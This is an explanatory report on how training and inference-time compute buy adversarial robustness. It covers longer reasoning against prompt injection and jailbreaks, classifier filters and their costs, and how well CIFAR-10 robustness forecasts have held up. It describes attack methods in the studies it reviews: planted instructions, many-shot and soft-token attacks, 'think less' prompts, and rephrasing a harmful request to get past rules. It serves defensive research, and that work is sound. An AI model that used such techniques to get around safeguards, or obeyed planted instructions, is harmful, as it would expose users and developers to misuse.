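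A forecast of training compute leaves out the compute a model uses after training. For an image classifier, the omission is usually small. The record CIFAR-10 network processed 500 million images in training, using the compute of 27 forward passes on each, so it would have to classify 13.5 billion images to use as much compute as its training did. Language models are different because developers can choose how much compute goes into each answer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and every extra token takes about two operations per parameter. If robustness comes from this inference-time compute, every answer requires more of it, and a training forecast counts none of it.

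### Longer reasoning without adversarial training

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied only the amount of reasoning they requested and the effort put into the attack. They did not train the models against the attacks or give them advance information about the attacks.

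Many of the tests were mathematics problems. The prompt told the model to ignore any text between two markers, and the attacker controlled that text. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another test, the model answered a factual question from a web page in which the attacker had planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". The measure of attack effort depended on the method:

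- A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of the wrong behaviour, so effort is the number of tokens.
- An automated attacker, itself a language model, revises its text after each failure, for up to 25 attempts.
- A soft-token attack uses the model's parameters to optimise the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Effort is the number of soft tokens or of optimisation steps.
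- On the web page, effort is the number of planted instructions.

Longer many-shot attacks succeeded more often on the mathematics problems, but for any fixed attack length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. On the web page, the success rate reached zero in most settings. Soft tokens were harder to resist, and although more reasoning helped on nearly all tasks, attacks with enough soft tokens still worked at the longest reasoning tested.

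Attack success did not always decline steadily with more reasoning. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, a little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful, probably because the model needed some computation to produce that output.

Adversarial training works best against attacks the defender already knows, as Howe and colleagues found with their spam filters. Asking a model to reason more doesn't require knowing the attack in advance, and it usually improves ordinary performance too.

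Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and about twice as many, 22.6, at the highest, with little difference among the three middle levels. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest and 19% at the highest. More reasoning helped, but it was far from stopping every attack.

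An attacker can also try to shorten the model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a "think less" prompt that worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. This attack is easier to detect than most because a developer can watch for unusually short reasoning.

### Why ambiguous rules are harder to defend

A mathematics problem has one right answer, so a model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice a mistake. It is harder to check whether an answer breaks a rule against helping with harmful activities. Even human judges often disagree about whether an answer is general information or practical help with, say, plagiarising an essay.

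The difference appeared in two tests with harmful requests. In one, Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 requests with 35 known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The models' worst responses became safer almost continuously as reasoning increased. In the other test, an automated attacker could rephrase the request freely. At every level of reasoning, it succeeded within a few attempts.

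The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent. For example, a request for help hiding something harmful became a request for an educational comparison of privacy tools. Answering the new request may not break any rule, so a model that reasons carefully about its rules may correctly answer it. The grader still counted the attack as a success if the answer was useful for the original purpose. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these successes to the mismatch between the grader and the models' rules rather than to a failure of robustness.

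That is a reasonable reading of the experiment, but it does little to help a developer who wants to prevent the harm. More reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but it cannot close loopholes in the rule. For such tasks, adding compute may lower attack success only to a floor that depends mostly on how the rules are written.

### Do the gains hold on other models?

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the idea again on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of the models' reasoning, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit, they inserted text that made it give a final answer, and if it stopped early, they added "Wait" to keep it going.

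The results were similar to OpenAI's. With the longest reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of instructions planted in its data, up from 35% with the shortest. It kept a secret key from attackers about 80% of the time, up from 60%. Longer reasoning made almost no difference to refusals of harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length.

These figures count only the final answer. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning itself contained the secret, the planted instruction's result or other unsafe text, and here longer reasoning was worse. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of planted-instruction tests with clean reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20%. A simple calculation helps to explain this. If each token has at least a probability *p* of being unsafe, the chance that at least one of *L* tokens is unsafe is at least

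$$1-(1-p)^{L}$$

If *p* is one in 10,000, the chance is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The real risk varies from token to token, but the chance still rises with the number of tokens.

How much this matters depends on the threat model. A secret in the reasoning is a leak if users can read it, but a planted instruction there does little harm if the final answer ignores it. Hiding the reasoning does not remove all the risk, because some models call outside tools while they reason. In a simulation of such calls, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

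Results on newer models are more mixed. *RedPhys* (2026), a platform for attacking models that deal with the physical world, ran Qwen3.5-9B on 400 cases. Turning reasoning on raised the success rate of planted instructions from 54.6% to about 67%, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues explicitly told their models in the prompt to ignore such instructions, and credit much of their gain in robustness to that, so a difference in prompts may explain the conflict.

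*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found a large benefit from more reasoning on harmful requests, where the earlier studies had found little. Its attacks split a request into pieces that look harmless until the model combines them. When the pieces were spread through a long text, safe responses from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b rose from 7% at low reasoning effort to 60% at medium and 76% at high. Most failures at low effort came from not recognising the harm, which reasoning can fix, unlike a loophole in the rules.

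Reasoning models also vary in how well they withstand pressure over several turns of conversation. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine of them in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* and found that most held up better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 compares attacks on the same models with and without reasoning. The attacks were planted instructions, refined over many attempts. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in some of these tests, and its last column shows the share with the company's filters added.

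| Task and model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 17.44% | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.41% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Using a computer, Sonnet 5 | 6.04% | 2.25% | 1.46% |
| Using a browser, Opus 4.8 | 17.8% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Using a browser, Opus 5 | 4.30% | 3.70% | 0% |

Reasoning cut attack success by more than half in two rows but nearly doubled it for Opus 4.8 in the browser. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 made a much larger difference than reasoning did. Part of the improvement in coding may be an artifact of the test, since the attacker had practised on earlier models. These figures are not enough to predict how much a given amount of extra reasoning would improve robustness.

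### Attacked images and the RICH hypothesis

Images were the clearest exception in OpenAI's experiments. A version of o1 that accepts images misclassified 46% of a set of attacked photographs with little reasoning and 39% with the most, even though the attacks were designed to fool other models.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling*, from a team led by Bartoldson, proposes the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) as an explanation. Under this hypothesis, extra inference-time compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Adversarial training creates that resemblance, so models that are already robust should gain the most from reasoning.

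In one example, the researchers had three image models describe an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, then gave each description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet to classify. The model without adversarial training described an abstract picture of a person swimming. Claude answered "seashore" whether it reasoned briefly or at length, because reasoning could not recover information that the description had lost. The most robust model described a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude named the wrong bird with little reasoning and the right one with more.

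The three models were versions of LLaVA with different amounts of adversarial training. The first test used PGD attacks to try to make each model give a wrong shape, colour or texture for an object. The defence was a sentence in the prompt stating the correct answer, with an instruction to trust the text over the image. Repeating the sentence five times was a crude way to add inference-time compute. In the second test, the models classified 200 attacked photographs, either directly or after writing out some reasoning.

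| Adversarial training | PGD steps needed, no sentence | PGD steps needed, five repeats | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The first test fits the hypothesis well. Adding the repeated sentence meant the attacker needed about 2.5 times as many steps against the most robust model, but hardly any more against the least robust. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 64/255, which is a very loose limit. With a limit of 16/255, the sentence also helped the lightly trained model, raising the number of steps needed from 18.8 to 27.2. This fits the idea that attacked images must stay close enough to the training data for the sentence to help.

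But the prompt contained the right answer, so this test measures whether a model can still follow instructions under attack more than whether it can work out what an image shows by reasoning. Some successful attacks on the most robust model also turned a ball into something like a cube. Those images may be invalid, in which case the model was right to change its answer.

The second test is closer to ordinary use but gives weaker support. The three models gained 6.5, 9.5 and 11 points, and on 200 images the smallest and largest gains differ by only nine images. The researchers report that only the two robust models improved significantly, but that does not show that they improved more. The pattern is clearer as a share of errors, because reasoning removed about 10% of the first model's mistakes and 29% of the third's. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained little. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B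 went from 27.0% to 27.5% and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B from 13% to 18%, so size alone does not seem to provide the benefit.

The team then gave light adversarial training to the image-processing part of InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters. Thousands of tokens of reasoning significantly improved accuracy on attacked images after this training, but not before it. However, reasoning helped less under some training settings that gave higher accuracy under attack from the start, perhaps because training had already captured most of the available gain. Those settings also lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

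For images, inference-time compute seems to supplement adversarial training more than replace it. The extra training can take fairly little compute, but most of the tests used small models, and none provided an estimate of how much training compute a given amount of reasoning could save.

### What filters cost and what they stop

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and run a second, usually smaller, model to check its inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which was trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. With these filters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked over 95% of attempts to obtain information about chemical weapons, compared with 14% without them. The filters increased the cost of running the model by 23.7% and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38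 percentage points.

The 23.7% is an estimate based on the cost per token in a sample of real conversations, and it assumes an efficient implementation. It also describes a different system from the earlier prototype that people attacked for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (one that works on most questions in a subject). That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. Larger filters caught more attacks, as did filters trained on more data, so filters also benefit from training compute.

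*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the compute needed for filtering. Its final system first uses a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already computed. For a 27-billion-parameter model, such a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while the model itself takes about 54 billion. Only the 5.5% of conversations that look suspicious go to a larger filter. The table compares the system's compute with the first generation's and shows how many serious vulnerabilities paid testers found. A vulnerability counted as serious if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

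| System | Compute for filtering | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One filter that reads both sides of the conversation | 150% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 |

The 3.5% is a share of the old filters' compute. If the old filters added 23.7% to the main model's compute, the new ones would add about 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% given in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The new system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

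The saving in compute is much better established than the gain in robustness. At the first generation's rate, testers would find about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between rounds. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the version with two filters, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

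Some attacks that get past filters also make the model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Other attacks may reduce accuracy less. These filters cover only weapons-related subjects, so protecting a model against every kind of misuse would probably take more than 1% extra compute.

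### When does a one-time cost beat a cost on every answer?

Suppose a developer can either train a model to resist attacks or add a defence that runs with every answer. Let the training take a share *s* of pretraining compute, which is 6*ND* for a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens. An answer of *t* tokens takes about 2*Nt* operations, and the other defence adds a fraction *h* to that. The two cost the same after *n* answers, where

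$$n=\frac{s\cdot 6ND}{h\cdot 2Nt}=\frac{3sD}{ht}$$

The number of parameters cancels out, so the break-even point does not depend directly on the size of the model.

As an example, assume 10 trillion training tokens, adversarial training that takes 1% of pretraining compute, and answers of 1,000 tokens. These figures do not describe any particular model. The last column also assumes a billion answers a day.

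| Compute added to every answer | Answers until costs are equal | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, like Anthropic's newer filters | 30 billion | 30 days |
| 23.7%, like the first generation | 1.3 billion | 30 hours |
| 100%, from doubling the tokens per answer | 300 million | 7 hours |
| 900%, from using ten times the tokens | 33 million | 48 minutes |

Beyond these break-even points, training takes less compute. For a widely used model, long reasoning on every answer would soon take more compute than a modest round of adversarial training, while a 1% filter could run for weeks before it did. If adversarial training took only 0.03% of pretraining compute, as it did for the largest spam filter in the previous section, even the 1% filter would break even after 900 million answers.

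The comparison assumes that both defences give the same protection, which nobody has shown. It also leaves out the compute needed to train the filter, and developers may have to repeat adversarial training when new attacks appear. A defence that runs when the model answers can be selective, as the probe is, so most harmless conversations need almost no extra compute.

### Is there one law for both kinds of compute?

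No study appears to have fitted a single scaling law for robustness that covers both training and inference-time compute. Zaremba and colleagues varied reasoning and attack effort on already-trained models. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* compared different amounts of adversarial training but did not fit a formula to the results. Ehghaghi and colleagues counted the attacker's operations, but used attacks that did not adapt to the defences. They also warn that an operation count leaves out practical limits such as memory and delay.

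To fit such a law, researchers would need to train models with different amounts of adversarial training, then test each at several reasoning lengths against attacks whose compute is known. Adding a term for reasoning to an existing training formula would probably not work, because it would predict the same benefit from reasoning for every model. In the image experiments, reasoning did little for models with no adversarial training and helped those with some. It helped less under some of the settings that had already made the model most robust.

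## How accurate have forecasts of robustness been?

Few people have published forecasts of robustness, and the ones we can check against later results were mostly wrong. In 2021, paid forecasters expected scores on CIFAR-10 to rise faster than they did. In 2023, a formula fitted to training runs implied that extra compute would add almost nothing, but a model trained with about 34 times the compute soon beat the formula's prediction by 11 points. Nobody has yet trained a network large enough to test the curve with the 90% ceiling.

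To predict when models will reach a given robustness score, a forecaster has to guess how many people will work on the problem, how much they will spend and what they will invent. A compute forecast only predicts the score that a given training recipe will reach with a given amount of compute. If researchers lose interest and nobody trains such a model, the predicted date will be wrong and the compute forecast will be untested.

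### The 2021 forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, launched a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate forecasts. Contestants predicted the best score on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave a full probability distribution for each date, so Steinhardt could check whether the result fell within the range they thought likely. The first results were:

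| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |

Robustness was the only benchmark where progress was slower than forecast. The contestants had given some probability to a score as low as 66.6%, whereas the MATH and MMLU results fell outside their 90% ranges.

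Still, a miss of 3.8 points is large for a score that was hardly moving. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reproduces part of the RobustBench leaderboard, lists a model from October 2020 that scored 65.87%. The record therefore rose by at most about 0.7 points in the 20 months before the first deadline. The contestants, who could enter forecasts until the end of September 2021, expected a rise of at least 3.8 points in the last nine of those months, so a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

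The record on the later deadlines was:

| Deadline | Best score under AutoAttack | Who reached it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2023 | 70.69% | Wang, Pang and colleagues, February 2023 |
| 30 June 2024 | 73.71% | Bartoldson and colleagues, April 2024 |
| 30 June 2025 | 73.71% | The same model |

In August 2023, between the first two of these deadlines, a modified WideResNet briefly held the record with 71.07%. Two other results could raise the last figure to about 75%. One is from a transformer that never appeared on the leaderboard, and the other is from a modified network whose score fell under a stronger attack.

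The contestants forecast a record of 70.4% for June 2022, and the record passed that level a little over seven months late. By June 2023 it was only 0.3 points above 70.4%, so a forecast of even half a point of further progress in the second year would also have been too high. For 2025, a forecast that added more than about 1.1 points a year to 70.4% would have been too high as well. The contestants had expected the record to rise by more than three times that amount in the first nine months.

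### How much can one benchmark show?

Steinhardt found the results somewhat worrying because they suggested that AI capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties lagged. That may be true, but a single robustness question is weak evidence for it.

These records move in jumps, so how accurate a forecast looks can depend on the exact timing of a result. The paper from February 2023 raised the CIFAR-10 record by four points. If the first deadline had been at the end of that month, the forecast of 70.4% would have looked excellent. The MATH record rose from about 7% to 50.3% with a single result, released on the day of the deadline. If that result had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of far too low.

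The contest's design may also have contributed to the errors. The prize money came to about $20 per person for each yearly question, and the site limited how wide a distribution people could enter. *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* describes finishing 70th out of 146 in the 2022 round despite missing badly on two questions. Steinhardt's review of the 2023 results covered MATH and MMLU but not robustness. Hypermind's forecasters were again far off on MMLU, while those on another site, Metaculus, did better.

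How fast robustness appears to improve depends on the benchmark. In 2024 the CIFAR-10 record rose by less than three points, while the ImageNet record under AutoAttack rose from 59.6% to 71.0%. The CIFAR-10 test also covers only tiny photographs and one threat model. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questions whether it is the right test, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) relays the criticisms that AutoAttack changes images enough to make the attack easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

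Forecasters have also predicted when a much harder goal will be met. On Metaculus' *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?*, 77 people gave a median date of 25 August 2026, with the middle half of the distribution between July 2024 and July 2029. The median date has passed, and classifiers still often fail against the far more restricted attacks on CIFAR-10, so the median was almost certainly too early.

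### Did the 2023 power law hold?

The power law that Debenedetti and colleagues fitted to their 320 models has an accuracy exponent of 0.01. Their best model scored 60.14% and used at most about 4 × 10^19 operations, counted the same way as the 1.4 × 10^21 for the record model. With about 34 times the compute, the formula predicts

$$60.14 \times 34^{0.01} \approx 62.3\%$$

The record model scored 73.71%. Rounding in the exponent doesn't explain the gap, since an exponent of 0.015 would still give only about 63%. Under the formula, reaching 73.71% would take nearly 700 million times the compute of the 60.14% model.

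Most of the difference came from better data and training settings. The table lists scores, starting with one of Debenedetti and colleagues' most compute-intensive runs and ending with the record. The first four rows are all for the same network, WideResNet-70-16.

| Training run | Operations | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| One million generated images, Debenedetti and colleagues' code | 4 × 10^19 | 59.92% |
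| The same settings, as another group originally reported them | 4 × 10^19 | 63.58% |
| 100 million generated images, five times as many passes | 2 × 10^20 | 66.11% |
| 50 million images from a better generator | 2 × 10^20 | 70.69% |
| Larger network, still better images, longer training | 1.4 × 10^21 | 73.71% |

Two of the four steps together added 8.2 of the 13.8 points without using more training compute than the step before. One was the better image generator, and the other was an unexplained difference between two groups' results with the same settings. These compute figures exclude the compute used to generate the images.

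When Debenedetti and colleagues published their formula in December 2023, the 70.69% result was ten months old, and the first lines of their paper mention the 71% record. The formula gives about 61% for the compute behind the 70.69% model. It was therefore already almost ten points too low for a published result, so it would be unfair to call the error a failure of foresight. The formula described the recipes they had run, with at most a million generated images, and did not extend to better ones. Their advice to look for better ways to generate and use extra data held up much better than the exponent.

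The later formula of Bartoldson and colleagues accounts for the number and quality of images, and its prediction for the same 70.69% model is just over one point too low. The comparison somewhat favors the formula, because they fitted it after that result came out and used images from the same generator. It is still good evidence that forecasts need to include data as well as compute.

### Has anyone tested the 90% ceiling?

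No training run since April 2024 seems to have tested the curve with the 90% ceiling. The highest score reported since then came from modifying an existing network without further training. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added a step before each activation function in the record model. The step replaces any value close to its average over the training images with that average. The researchers argue that small variations around the average carry little information about the image but are useful to an attacker. They tried several thresholds for how close a value must be and chose the one that gave the most robustness without hurting ordinary accuracy.

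The change raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 1.6 points. According to the main formula, getting the same gain through more training would take about four times the compute. However, the gain disappears under the attack adapted to the change, so the added step may have caused AutoAttack to overstate the model's robustness. Amini and colleagues explain that no gradient passes through a value that the step has replaced, which would make training difficult. The missing gradients would also give a gradient-based attack less information to use.

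The transformer that scored 74.97% in 2025 involved new training, but the formula describes only WideResNets, and the score is below every estimate of the ceiling. With the best images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, the limit under PGD is about 84% in the main formula and 79% in the flexible one. A WideResNet that scored 80% with images of that quality would contradict the flexible formula, and one that scored 85% would contradict both.

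A more informative test is feasible. By a rough calculation from the published fits, a WideResNet trained with 10^23 operations on images of that quality should score between 77% and 78% under PGD if the main formula is right, and nearly 82% if the loss has no floor and keeps following a power law. Repeated runs of the same recipe differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so one run could distinguish between these predictions, though it could not settle whether the ceiling for perfect images is 87% or 90%.

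Such a run would use about 70 times the compute of the record model, but a five-thousandth of the compute of the largest known training run. A thousand H100 chips at top speed would finish it in under three days. The run would also need about 7 billion generated images, more than 20 times the number used for the record model. This would be a small project for a leading AI company, though a big one for a university.

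Forecasts for language models have an even shorter track record. The only test of the defence-compute exponent used the held-out Pythia model, which is just twice the size of the next largest.

### Why the forecasts go wrong

Changes in the training recipe have caused the largest errors so far. A formula that only counts operations can't account for a better image generator. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025), the comparison of 36 vision models described earlier, found a similar pattern outside adversarial training. On average, ten times the data reduced the attack success rate by 3.2% and a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. Yet some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more images that were less carefully selected. These percentages don't apply to PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, but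 the comparison is another sign that data quality can matter more than quantity.

Forecasts may rely on robustness scores that stronger attacks later lower, though the corrections are usually tiny for adversarially trained models. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested a new attack on leading models for CIFAR-100, a version of the benchmark with 100 classes. One model's accuracy fell from 38.83% under AutoAttack to 38.79% under the new attack, and another's stayed at 39.18%.

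In August 2024, researchers reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any adversarial training, using a network that combined predictions from several of its layers and several resolutions of each image. That November, another group showed that the method mostly hid the gradients that attacks rely on, and that an attack adapted to it removed most of the apparent robustness. If the original result had held up, a near-record score would have needed none of the compute that adversarial training uses to generate attacks, and every forecast based on that compute would have been far too high.

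Even when a model's robustness score holds up, sources can report different figures for it. In July 2026 Bunzel listed the modified record model at its AutoAttack score, 75.28%, while RobustBench uses the 73.10% from the adapted attack. A forecast of 74% for that date would be too low by the first figure and too high by the second.

Forecasts of dates also depend on how many people are working on the problem. From June 2022 to April 2024 the record rose by about 3.9 points a year. At that rate it would have reached about 82% by July 2026, but Bunzel found no leaderboard entries from after 2024. It is hard to tell whether progress stopped because the problem became too hard or because researchers moved on to language models. Nobody has run the test that would take little compute, which suggests that lack of interest is at least part of the reason.

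The closer a target accuracy is to a ceiling, the more a small error in accuracy changes the compute estimate. Near the current record, with the best images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, one point of accuracy corresponds to about 2.5 times the compute, so a formula that is off by a point is still useful for planning the next run. Between 88% and 89% with perfect images, one point corresponds to more than a thousand times the compute.
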